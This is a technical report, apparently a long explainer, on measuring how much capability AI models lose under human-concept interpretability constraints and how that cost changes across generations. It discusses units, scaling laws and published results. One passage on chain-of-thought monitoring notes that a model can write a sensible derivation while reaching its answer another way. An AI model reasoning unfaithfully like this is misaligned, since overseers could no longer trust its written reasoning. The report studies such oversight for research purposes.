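# Measuring the capability cost of human-concept constraints across generations of AI models

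## What the cost is and why its trend is disputed

A human-concept constraint requires an AI model's computation or reasoning to pass through concepts or language that people understand. Developers impose such constraints because an ordinary language model produces its answers through billions of arithmetic operations on numbers that nobody has named, so people can't read how it reached them. If the model has to use named concepts or write out its reasoning, people can inspect and correct those concepts or that reasoning. The capability cost is the ability the model may lose because the constraint can rule out computations that would have helped.

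For most purposes, the trend in the cost matters more than its current size. A generation here means a set of models from one period that share a training recipe and a scale of compute. If the cost stays the same from one generation to the next, developers can plan for it. If it grows, constrained models fall further behind with each generation, and the pressure to drop the constraint rises. Researchers have given serious reasons to expect either outcome. The evidence so far is hard to interpret, largely because figures for successive generations rarely measure the same thing.

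### Tokens, loss, compute and scaling laws

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer splits the text using a fixed list of tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) whose predictions all pass through a layer of concepts. Its tokenizer uses a list of 100,281 tokens. Another tokenizer would split the same page into a different number of tokens.

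For each token it has to predict, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Prediction loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over a text, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that always gave it a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 nats.

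Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A common approximation is six times the parameter count times the number of training tokens. For Steerling-8B, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, that gives about 6.5 × 10²² FLOPs. Madsen and colleagues give 7.6 × 10²², using a formula that also covers the attention mechanism and the concept layer.

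A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts loss from compute, or from model size and data. The usual form is L = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to small training runs. The two fractions shrink as the model and its data grow. L∞ is the loss floor, the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. These curves are shallow, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. In the simplest fit that Madsen and colleagues made to ordinary next-token models, loss scales as compute to the power −0.060, so ten times the compute lowers it by about 13 percent.

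### Three kinds of constraint

A concept bottleneck is a layer that rewrites a model's internal state as a weighted sum of concepts before the model computes its output. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) used one to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. They had ChatGPT propose 208 concepts, trained a layer with one unit per concept, and classified each review using a weighted sum of those units. The constrained model got 94.07 percent of the test set right, against 94.62 percent for the same underlying network without the bottleneck. When the researchers skipped the step of using the training labels to correct the concept scores, the constrained model got 90.12 percent. Including that step therefore cut the cost from 4.5 points to about half a point, with the same base model and concepts.

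Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has applied the idea to models that write text, as described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025). Like other language models, the network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. Two small added components then estimate how strongly each concept is present. Each concept has a vector, which the model multiplies by the concept's strength. The model adds up the results and passes only this sum to the layer that picks the next token. Some concepts have human labels, such as "legal" or "apology", but many more are unlabelled, and the model uses these for whatever the labelled ones miss.

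A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers fit to the internal states of a model that has already been trained. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard definition. The encoder turns an internal state x into a much longer list, f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), and the decoder rebuilds the state as x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. The W's and b's are fitted numbers, and σ is a simple function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. Training the autoencoder pushes most entries of f to zero, so the rebuilt state is a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and one well-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

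The dictionary becomes a constraint when researchers replace x with x̂ and run the rest of the model on it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that when this was done to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features, the loss matched that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute, a tenfold capability cost. Nobody chose those features for their meaning, and people name them afterwards, where they can. The tenfold figure therefore measures the capability lost by restricting a trained model to a sparse dictionary, whether or not the entries mean anything to a human reader.

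A constraint can also apply to what a model writes. Asked how many minutes lie between 9:40 and 11:05, a model may have to write that 20 minutes remain until 10:00 and that 65 more follow before answering 85. Practitioners call these written steps a chain of thought. The constraint has a capability cost when the model would have done better with denser notes that no person could follow. What developers give up to keep the reasoning checkable is sometimes called the monitorability tax. Written steps can constrain a model less than they seem to. As Madsen and colleagues point out, ordinary training does not tie the text to the model's internal computation, so a model can write a sensible derivation but reach its answer another way.

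### The cost as a difference between two systems

Each of these costs is measured by comparing the constrained model with a baseline, an unconstrained model. If the constrained model has a loss of 2.60 nats and the baseline has a loss of 2.50 on the same text, the loss gap is 0.10. The measured cost includes the effects of any other differences between the two models, as well as the effect of the constraint.

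A trend compares two such differences. If C₁ and B₁ are the losses of the constrained model and the baseline in one generation, and C₂ and B₂ are their losses in the next, the change in cost is (C₂ − B₂) − (C₁ − B₁). An influence that moves both systems equally within a generation cancels out, as does one that favours the baseline by the same amount in both generations. An influence affects the result only if it moves the two systems by different amounts and the gap between those amounts changes from one generation to the next.

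In a hypothetical example, the constrained model and its baseline have losses of 2.60 and 2.50 nats in the first generation and 2.30 and 2.20 in the second, so the cost is 0.10 nats in both. If only the second baseline gets better-filtered training data, and this lowers its loss by 0.05 nats, the gap grows to 0.15. A chart would then show the cost of human concepts rising by half, even though the effect of the constraint hadn't changed.

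Protein models supply a real case. Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, trained models of amino-acid sequences with a bottleneck of 718 concepts and tested them on 10,000 antibodies. They set the results beside two unconstrained families, ESM2 and LBSTER. The scores are perplexities (the exponential of the loss, so lower is again better):

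| Model | 24M parameters | 150M | 650M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 4.29 | 3.20 | 2.48 | 2.50 |
| ESM2 | – | 4.84 | 3.41 | 3.01 |
| LBSTER | 8.20 | 2.97 | – | – |

Converted to nats, the constrained model is ahead of ESM2 by 0.41 at 150 million parameters and by 0.19 at 3 billion. Part of this gap, perhaps all of it, has nothing to do with human concepts, because ESM2 came from a different group with its own training recipe. The figures therefore can't establish that concepts improve a model, or that the benefit more than halves with size, which would count as a rising cost. Against LBSTER, the constrained model is 0.65 nats ahead at the smallest size and 0.07 behind at the next. The table can't establish a trend, though it supports the conclusion that the bottleneck did no great harm.

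### Why the cost might grow

A stronger model may be stronger because it has concepts that people lack. If so, limiting models to human concepts excludes more of what makes them good as they get stronger. The standard example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any human.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack. They took positions in which AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to weaker alternatives, and solved for a direction in the network's internal state that scores higher along the preferred line. They treated each direction as a candidate concept and kept it only if training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions improved its performance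 on new positions of the same kind. This test of teachability discarded 97.6 percent of the candidates. They dropped 27.1 percent of the rest as insufficiently novel, because the internal states that human games produce could describe them about as well as the states from AlphaZero's own games.

Four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then tried puzzles built on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. They solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to a square where a pawn will attack it and force it to retreat, because that pawn move weakens the Black king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work.

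The study had four players and no untaught comparison group, so it is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues also describe it. The puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and the players may have begun to look for stranger moves. A bigger gap for measuring capability cost is that nobody made AlphaZero play with human concepts alone and counted the games it lost. The study makes it credible that machine-only concepts exist, but it doesn't show how much capability a model would lose if they were forbidden.

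The grandmasters did learn, and if people can pick up a machine's concepts, the stock of human concepts is not fixed. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues for coining new words for machine concepts, much as chess players came to share "fork" and "pin". A constraint whose vocabulary grew in this way might keep pace with the model, but it would be a different constraint in each generation, which would make a trend harder to plot.

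Earlier work on AlphaZero gives some support to both sides. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a linear formula could predict human chess concepts from the network's internal state at successive points in training. For many concepts it could, at least in part, even though the network had never seen a human game. But the match with one concept, the "threats" score in the conventional chess program Stockfish 8, rose during training and then fell as AlphaZero grew stronger. Stockfish's score for material, the value of the pieces on the board, also became harder to predict from the later layers. AlphaZero may have outgrown these concepts, or it may, much less troublingly, have found better versions of them than Stockfish's formulas.

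### Why it might hold still or shrink

In December 2025, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs made the opposite claim, that interpretability "behaves like a fixed tax". Their evidence was that models improved with compute at about the same rate with or without the concept layer.

One reason to expect this is that the concepts take up a smaller share of a larger model's capacity. With a fixed list of concepts, the concept layer grows only in proportion to the network's width, while the network as a whole grows much faster. In the company's August 2026 follow-up, Madsen and colleagues put the layer's share at about 89 percent of all parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and about 4 percent in Steerling-8B.

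Larger models may also represent human concepts more cleanly, though the two Guide Labs publications differ a little on this. In the first, accuracy at detecting labelled concepts stayed flat as models grew. In the second, which used other measures, detection improved with compute, as did the match between each concept's name and the words it promotes. Guide Labs' whole approach depends on the answer, so an outside replication would be very useful.

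Work on a different kind of restriction suggests the same conclusion. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models that have most of their connections set to zero. On simple tasks, the part of the network that performs the task was roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of comparable loss. Zeroing more connections reduced capability, but making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero connections fixed improved both capability and interpretability. How far this improvement continues is uncertain. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), interpretability remains hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and the method needs substantially more compute than ordinary training. Sparse connections also don't require a model to use human concepts, so these results are only an analogy for the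 effect of human-concept constraints.

Both expectations could be right. Spare capacity gives a model more room, but the AlphaZero argument is about which concepts the model can use, and extra room does not help it use a concept that the constraint forbids. The cost could be small and steady on ordinary web text, where human topics cover most of what matters, and rise on problems at the edge of a model's ability. The cost could also look flat because unlabelled concepts carry everything that the labelled ones miss, in which case the constraint barely restricts the model.

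### What a comparable figure has to fix

Telling these possibilities apart takes a metric that settles six choices before anyone compares generations.

1. The unit. On logarithmic axes the Guide Labs results form nearly parallel lines, which means a constant ratio between the two losses. The gap in nats then shrinks as both losses fall, so the same result is "fixed" in one unit and "falling" in another.
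2. The test text, the tokenizer and the loss floor. A loss per token changes when the tokens do, even if the model predicts the text equally well.
3. Whether the constraint binds, meaning that it stops the model from using some information it would otherwise use.
4. The concept vocabulary, which is the set of named human concepts that the constrained model may use. A longer list is a looser constraint.
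5. The baseline. In the protein comparison, a change of baseline was enough to turn a lead into a deficit at the same model size.
6. The elicitation: the prompting, tools, thinking time and fine-tuning that bring out what each system can do. If engineers spend a year learning to get the best from unconstrained models and a week on constrained ones, part of the measured cost is the missing year.

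## Choosing the unit in which cost is reported

Suppose a constrained model's loss is 0.05 nats above its baseline's in two successive generations. The cost is constant when measured in loss, but it can have risen by three quarters when measured in training compute, because each further hundredth of a nat takes more compute to gain than the last. The five candidate units are the loss gap, the fraction of loss recovered, the accuracy gap on a test, the cost multiplier, and the distance on a common ability scale. Because a cost can rise in one unit and fall in another, researchers need to choose the unit before they look at the results.

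### Loss gaps and the fraction of loss recovered

The loss gap is the easiest to measure, since it needs only two models and one text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, which covers models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, reports the rise in loss when the researchers replace the original internal state with the rebuilt one. Comparing such gaps across generations assumes that a nat is worth the same at a loss of 2.8 as at a loss of 2.2. That is true for compressing text, but not for measuring how far a constraint sets a developer back, because the same reduction in loss is much more expensive for the developer at 2.2.

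The same paper also reports the share of variance explained, which measures how closely the rebuilt state matches the original but does not measure the effect on the model's output. When the researchers targeted 160 active features per token instead of 80, the variance explained barely changed, but predictions generally came closer to the original model's. A faithful reconstruction is therefore weak evidence of a low capability cost.

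The fraction of loss recovered puts the loss gap on a scale from 0 to 100 percent:

fraction recovered = (L_zero − L_constrained) / (L_zero − L_baseline)

Here L_zero is the loss when researchers replace the internal state with zeros. A score of 100 percent means the constraint does no damage, and a score of 0 means it does as much damage as zeroing the layer. But zeroing a layer in the main path of a language model wrecks the model, so almost any constraint looks good by comparison.

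OpenAI's 2024 autoencoder for GPT-4, described earlier, is the standard example. Its effect on the model was equivalent to a tenfold cut in pretraining compute, yet its recovery score was 98.2 percent, which suggests almost no loss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives the recovery score in a footnote, "for completeness", and recommends the compute figure instead.

Both figures can be true. Suppose that zeroing the state raises the loss by 8 nats. A score of 98.2 percent then leaves 0.144 nats unrecovered, and a strong model may need about ten times the compute to reduce its loss by that much. The score also depends on how researchers disable the layer. Instead of zeroing each activation, they could freeze it at its average value, as *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* does when it isolates the parts of a network that perform a task. If that raised the loss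 by only 4 nats, the same autoencoder would score 96.4 percent.

None of this matters much when researchers rank several autoencoders on one model, as in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), because L_zero and L_baseline are then the same for all of them. Across generations, L_zero changes with the model, so any trend in the fraction recovered partly reflects changes in how badly models fail when a layer is deleted.

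### The cost multiplier

The GPT-4 compute figure is an instance of the cost multiplier. Let L_baseline(C) be the loss that the unconstrained recipe reaches with training compute C, and let L_constrained(C) be the loss that the constrained recipe reaches with the same compute. The cost multiplier m is the number for which

L_baseline(C/m) = L_constrained(C)

A constrained model trained with compute C performs only as well as a baseline trained with compute C/m. For GPT-4 with its autoencoder, m was 10.

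The definition comes from research on progress in training methods, which measures how much compute a better method saves. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define a compute-equivalent gain function f(C) for two training methods. The second method with compute C/f(C) gives the same performance as the first with compute C. If the first method is the constrained recipe and the second is the baseline, f(C) is the cost multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute, whereas earlier work mostly treated it as a single number. They use "multiplier" only for the function's value at a chosen C.

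A multiplier can also be converted into a delay. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows about 4.1 times a year. At that rate, a multiplier of 10 is a delay of about 20 months, and a multiplier of 1.38 is a delay of less than three months.

Suppose now that the baseline follows a scaling law with a loss floor L∞, so that L_baseline(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α. Call the second term the reducible loss, since more compute can still remove it. If the constrained model's loss is higher by a gap g, the definition becomes

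L∞ + A·(C/m)^−α = L∞ + A·C^−α + g

Subtracting the floor from both sides, dividing by A·C^−α and taking the root gives

m = (1 + g / (A·C^−α))^(1/α)

So the multiplier m depends on the gap as a share of the reducible loss. As compute grows, the reducible loss shrinks, and the same gap in nats becomes a larger share of it. The exponent 1/α magnifies this effect because α is small. An error in the loss floor also carries over into m, because it shifts the reducible loss.

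In an invented example, the baseline's loss is L = 1.8 + C^−0.15, with C in units of the first generation's compute, and the second generation has 1,000 times as much compute. In the first generation, the constrained model's loss is 0.05 nats higher than the baseline's. The table shows two possible second generations, one where the gap is still 0.05 nats and one where it has fallen to 0.02. To calculate the fraction recovered, we assume that zeroing the layer gives a loss of 11 nats in every case.

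| | First generation | Second, gap still 0.05 | Second, gap down to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline loss (nats) | 2.800 | 2.155 | 2.155 |
| Constrained loss (nats) | 2.850 | 2.205 | 2.175 |
| Fraction of loss recovered | 99.39% | 99.43% | 99.77% |
| Cost multiplier | 1.38 | 2.41 | 1.44 |

If the gap stays constant, the cost is flat when measured in nats, falls slightly when measured by the fraction recovered, and rises from 1.38 to 2.41 when measured as a compute multiplier. A third generation with another thousandfold increase in compute and the same gap would have a multiplier of 9.3. If the gap instead falls to 0.02 in the second generation, the cost in nats drops by 60 percent, but the multiplier still rises slightly, to 1.44. The gap would have to shrink to about 0.018 to keep the multiplier at 1.38.

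Measuring m takes more work than measuring a loss gap, because researchers need the baseline's loss at several levels of compute. These extra runs use less compute than the constrained run when m is above 1, since the matching baseline uses C/m. But researchers can't read the matching point off the log of one large baseline run. Developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) towards the end of training, which reduces the loss. A half-finished run therefore has a higher loss than a finished run with the same compute. In their scaling study at Guide Labs, Madsen and colleagues took checkpoints from the main phase of each run and gave each its own final decay. They first tried estimating the final losses, which takes less compute, but this gave inconsistent results across model families and sizes.

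### How the multiplier changes with compute

Whether m grows depends on how the constrained model's scaling curve differs from the baseline's. Suppose first that the two curves have the same floor and exponent, but the constrained model has a larger coefficient, A′ instead of A. Then m = (A′/A)^(1/α), which does not depend on C. The constraint wastes the same share of compute at every scale, and the gap in nats shrinks along with the reducible loss.

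If the constrained curve has a smaller exponent α′, the multiplier grows as C^(1 − α′/α). Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The LSTM was 7.9 times less efficient at a loss of 5.3 nats and 29 times less efficient at a loss of 4.4 nats. Their fitted exponents were 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, which implies that the multiplier nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. They also compared a modern transformer with one that lacked four later improvements. Those exponents were almost equal (0.093 and 0.089), and the researchers treat the gain from the improvements as independent of scale. The models had at most 29 million parameters, so the study is much better evidence that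 multipliers can depend on scale than for the size of any multiplier in frontier models.

The constrained model may also have a higher loss floor. This follows from the AlphaZero argument if some useful concepts are permanently off limits, because no amount of compute then lets the constrained model make the predictions that depend on them. As compute increases, the gap in nats levels off at the difference between the two floors, but the multiplier grows without limit, because the baseline can match the constrained model with a finite amount of compute, however much the constrained model uses. One of the more pessimistic theories therefore predicts a constant loss gap, so a constant gap is not reassuring unless the multiplier has also been checked.

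In this last case, the direction of the comparison also matters. Once the baseline's loss is below the constrained model's floor, no amount of extra compute will let the constrained model match it. Gundlach and colleagues note the same difficulty with any method whose performance levels off. The definition used here avoids this problem by measuring how much compute the baseline needs to match the constrained model, since a baseline that can reach a lower loss can normally also be trained to a higher one.

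A multiplier can also fall and then rise as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues compare two rules for dividing compute between model size and data. The earlier "Kaplan" rule puts most extra compute into a larger model, and the later "Chinchilla" rule splits it about equally. If the second rule is right, their formula gives the cost of following the first as a factor of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, almost exactly 1 at 10¹⁹, and about 7 at 10²³. Someone who measured only the first two points would have reported that the cost was vanishing. A change in the multiplier between two generations is therefore weak evidence about its value in a third.

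These distinctions affect how to read Guide Labs' main claim. Madsen and colleagues report that adding the concept layer shifts the scaling exponents "by a small, fixed per-backbone offset" and conclude that the cost does not grow with scale. If that offset applies to the exponent relating loss to compute, the conclusion doesn't follow in this unit. A fixed offset in the exponent makes the multiplier change steadily with compute, rising if the constrained model's exponent is smaller and falling if it is larger. The change may well be slight. With invented exponents of 0.060 for the baseline and 0.058 for the constrained model, and no loss floor, a thousandfold increase in compute would raise the multiplier by about 26 percent, which is tolerable for most purposes.

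Small errors in fitted curves cause large errors in multipliers. Madsen and colleagues predicted Steerling-8B's loss from small training runs to within 0.11 nats, which is reasonably accurate for a loss forecast. On the invented curve above, an error of that size at the second generation's scale would change the multiplier by a factor of six. Gundlach and colleagues tested their own extrapolation by changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 percent in each direction. Their estimate of the total efficiency gain up to 2023 was 3,360, but it ranged from 485 to 35,860 under these changes, even with the curves held fixed at a compute level where they had data. A multiplier extrapolated far beyond the measured runs should be reported with this kind of interval or left out of the chart.

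Researchers also can't safely multiply the costs of separate constraints. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the individual gains between their LSTM and their modern transformer, the product was 21.7, but the measured gain from all the changes together was 7.9. If a concept bottleneck has a multiplier of 2 and another constraint has a multiplier of 3, a model with both might have a multiplier well below 6, or above it. Researchers have to train the combined model to find out.

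### Multipliers published since 2024

The GPT-4 figure gives m for only one model and one dictionary. The autoencoder replaced the internal state at only one layer, five sixths of the way through the network. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* also reports that, with the number of active features fixed, larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error. This suggests a dictionary of constant size would do more damage to a larger model. But reconstruction error doesn't measure capability, and multipliers for a series of increasingly large models would have been far more useful here.

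Two later results use the same unit. In November 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* estimated that models with most connections set to zero need 100 to 1,000 times the training and inference compute of ordinary models of comparable capability. That range is too wide to support a trend. Some of the extra compute is also due to current engineering, since the researchers expect savings from better optimisation and from software that takes advantage of the zeros.

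The second is *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, July 2026). They placed a sparse bottleneck before every feed-forward block of a transformer and trained the network with the bottlenecks in place. They estimate that a model with 1.3 billion parameters costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as an ordinary one of similar capability. In the main comparison behind this estimate, the constrained model reached a loss of 2.808 nats after 20 billion tokens, and an ordinary model of the same scale reached 2.828 after 3 billion. The ratio of tokens is 6.7, and the rest of the estimate presumably comes from the extra computation that the bottlenecks add for each token.

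In the smaller pair, with about 200 million parameters, the ordinary model needed 2.13 billion tokens to match the constrained model's loss after 20 billion, a ratio of 9.4. But 20 billion tokens is about 100 per parameter for the small model and about 15 for the large one, so the two comparisons come from very different stages of training, and the fall in the ratio from 9.4 to 6.7 may not mean that the penalty shrinks with size. Mack and colleagues also matched losses only to within 1 percent, or about 0.028 nats for the larger pair. On the transformer curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to other text, lowering the loss by 0.028 nats from the larger pair's level takes nearly 40 percent more compute.

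Neither result is about human concepts. Mack and colleagues generate the directions in their dictionary by a fixed arithmetic rule, and a feature's meaning, if it has one, emerges in training. Nobody seems to have published a cost multiplier for a language model constrained to named human concepts. Guide Labs comes closest, since it has trained constrained and unconstrained models over three orders of magnitude of compute, which provides the data needed to calculate one.

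The company's headline comparison does not determine the multiplier m. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of open models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. That range does not bound m, because Steerling-8B scores somewhat lower than those models, and an unconstrained model trained with equally little compute might too. The other models also come from other developers and were trained on different data. The result is compatible with a large multiplier or with none.

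These cases also show that "compute" needs a definition. Mack and colleagues devote much of their ingenuity to calculating feature directions on the chip instead of fetching them from memory, which saves time and storage more than arithmetic. The multiplier could therefore differ a good deal depending on whether it is measured in FLOPs or processor hours. Guide Labs' models also need concept labels, and its labelling system annotated more than a trillion tokens. The company's formula for training compute excludes that labelling because it counts only operations inside the model. A developer who can reuse the labels for many models may reasonably exclude it too, but should say so.

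### Accuracy gaps and test ceilings

Loss is an average over every token in a text, most of which are easy to predict, and people who use models care more about whether the models can solve problems. Results from Mack and colleagues show that models with similar loss can score differently on a task. One of their larger models, trained with additional objectives meant to sharpen its features, had a loss of 2.842 nats, compared with 2.828 for the ordinary model. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 26.4 percent and the ordinary model scored 29.3 percent. The version without those objectives scored 31.1 percent. A multiplier based on LAMBADA would therefore differ from one based on loss, so anyone reporting a multiplier has to state which performance measure the two models were equal on.

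The accuracy gap in percentage points is a poor unit for tracking trends because scores can't go above 100 percent, so two models that both do well on a test must have similar scores. The usual remedy is to convert the scores to logits. The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, and it has no upper or lower limit.

In another invented case, the constraint always lowers the model's score by 0.5 logits. When the baseline scores 60 percent, the constrained model scores 47.6, a cost of 12.4 points. When a later baseline scores 95 percent on the same test, the constrained model scores 92.0, a cost of 3.0 points. A chart of percentage points would show the cost falling by three quarters, even though the effect in logits is unchanged. A chart of the ratio of error rates would show the cost rising, because the constrained model makes 1.31 times as many errors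 as the baseline in the first case and 1.60 times as many in the second. The cost in percentage points also looks small on very hard tests. If the baseline scores 5 percent, the same 0.5-logit reduction lowers the score by only 1.9 points.

The film-review classifier described earlier lost about half a point to its concept bottleneck, which sounds negligible partly because film reviews are an easy test. That loss is a handicap of 0.10 logits, which would lower the score by about 2.5 points on a test where the baseline scored 60 percent. The version without corrected concept scores had a handicap of 0.66 logits, or about 16 points on such a test.

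Differences in logits are reliable only if a perfect model would score 100 percent. Suppose that 8 percent of a test's questions have wrong answer keys, so that a perfect model scores 92. The constant handicap of 0.5 logits would then measure 0.46 when the baseline gets 60 percent of the sound questions right, and 0.23 when it gets 95 percent right. Test errors alone can thus produce a convincing decline in the measured handicap as models improve. Guessing causes a similar problem at low scores, since a model that knows nothing scores about 25 percent on questions with four options.

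### A common ability scale

Switching to a harder test when the old one becomes too easy keeps scores away from the ceiling, but then the two generations' scores come from different tests. Psychologists and examination boards have long had the same problem with people, and they use item response theory to address it. It assigns an ability to each person and a difficulty to each question (an "item"), and models the chance of a right answer as a function of the difference between them.

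Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply a version of this to whole tests. Most of the team worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Writing θ for a model's ability, d for a test's difficulty and a for the test's slope, their model is

score = σ(a·(θ − d)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. The slope measures how quickly scores rise with ability, and it is low for benchmarks that mix easy and hard questions. The researchers fitted the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method, with a rescaled score and data that Epoch keeps up to date.

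Results from models that have taken both tests can be used to put the tests on a common scale. Suppose tests X and Y both have a slope of 1, and one model scores 88 percent on X and 50 percent on Y. The model is then 2 units above the difficulty of X and exactly at the difficulty of Y, so Y is 2 units harder. Now suppose the first generation took only X, where the baseline model scored 60 percent and the constrained model 47.6 percent. The second generation took only Y, where the baseline model scored 73.1 percent and the constrained model 62.2 percent. The drops of 12.4 and 10.9 points are on different tests, so they don't show whether the capability cost changed, but on the common scale both are 0.5 units.

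That conclusion depends on the slopes. If Y really had a slope of 2, the second gap would be 0.25 units, and the capability cost would have halved. Researchers can't estimate both the slope and the difficulty of a new test from one shared model, and they can do so from two only if the models' abilities are well apart and their scores are free of noise. In practice, linking the tests convincingly requires a good number of shared models over a range of abilities. Where researchers have results for individual questions, they can also include some of the same questions in both tests. Ho and colleagues used average scores because results for individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks.

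Even in their data, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, and that was after they dropped every model tested on three benchmarks or fewer. Experimental constrained models would often fail that filter because they tend to come from small teams that run a handful of tests. Anyone who wants to place these models on the scale will probably have to run the missing tests first.

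Assuming a single ability is a bigger worry for this subject than for most. Ho and colleagues found that one number predicts scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks that had more than 40 scores. But Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. A human-concept constraint might well have a similarly uneven effect, which a single ability score would hide by averaging. If the tests shift towards subjects that human concepts cover well, the average cost will fall even though the constraint hasn't changed.

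Flawed and saturated tests are a problem here too, because the fitted curve normally rises to 100 percent. Most models score near zero on very new tests, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests as a result. The external scores they used also came from evaluations with different prompts and tools. The method gives each benchmark equal weight, so splitting one into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

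A distance on this scale can be roughly converted into a multiplier on training compute. Ho and colleagues model ability as k·ln(F) + b, where F is training compute and b reflects the quality of the training method. If the constraint lowers ability by Δ without changing k, the multiplier is e^(Δ/k). Their average k is 0.168, so a constrained model 0.3 units behind its baseline would need about 6 times as much compute to match it. But that average comes from just three families of Llama models, whose values range from 0.12 to 0.20, which would put the multiplier anywhere from 4.5 to 12. The formula also assumes that the multiplier is the same at every level of compute, so it can't be used to test whether the multiplier depends on compute.

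### What to report together

The cost multiplier should be the main figure for loss, because it is the only one of the five that states the cost in terms of something developers buy. It should never appear alone. A useful report for one generation would contain:

- The raw losses of the constrained model and the baseline on the same text, with the training compute of each. Readers can then recalculate the gap, or redo the multiplier with a different loss floor.
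- The multiplier itself, with an uncertainty range and the compute at which it applies. The report should also state the range of compute that the baseline runs cover, and whether compute means arithmetic operations or processor time.
- The extra compute that the constrained model needs each time someone uses it. The multiplier covers training only, and for weight-sparse models the inference bill is just as bad.
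- Both models' scores on the same test questions, subject by subject, in percent and in logits. Tests on which the baseline scores between roughly 20 and 80 percent are the most informative, provided that someone has checked the answer keys.

The distance between the two models on a common ability scale is also worth reporting once both have taken enough tests that other models have taken. Until then, logit gaps on shared questions are safer. A claim about a trend also requires multipliers that all refer to the same kind of baseline, because changing the reference method can make growth appear or disappear.

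The loss multiplier and the test results may show different trends. If the multiplier stays near 1 while the logit gap on hard mathematics widens from one generation to the next, the constraint is probably impairing hard mathematics more in newer models. The multiplier doesn't reflect this because few tokens in ordinary text depend on that ability. Averaging the two results into one score would hide the difference between them.

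## Making losses comparable: tokenizers, test text and loss floors

Loss gaps and cost multipliers are both calculated from a measured loss, usually in nats per token. That loss depends on the tokenizer and the test text, and a multiplier calculated from a fitted scaling law also depends on the loss floor. Developers change their tokenizers and test texts between generations, and researchers refit the floor each time. Any of these changes can alter the measured capability cost even if the constraint stays the same.

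### From loss per token to bits per byte

A model's total loss on a text is the sum of its losses on the individual tokens. If a new tokenizer cuts the text into fewer, longer tokens, the total stays roughly the same, so the average loss per token rises. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) reports this for one network design with token lists of 512 to 128,000 entries. *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024) explains that the loss per token rises because a longer list gives the model more possibilities to choose between.

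The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the length of the raw text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. (An English letter normally takes one byte.) Suppose a tokenizer turns a text of B bytes into N tokens, and the model's average loss is L nats per token. The total loss is N × L nats. One bit is ln 2 nats, or about 0.693, so the total is N × L / ln 2 bits. Dividing by B, and writing T = B/N for the average number of bytes per token, gives

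bits per byte = L / (ln 2 × T)

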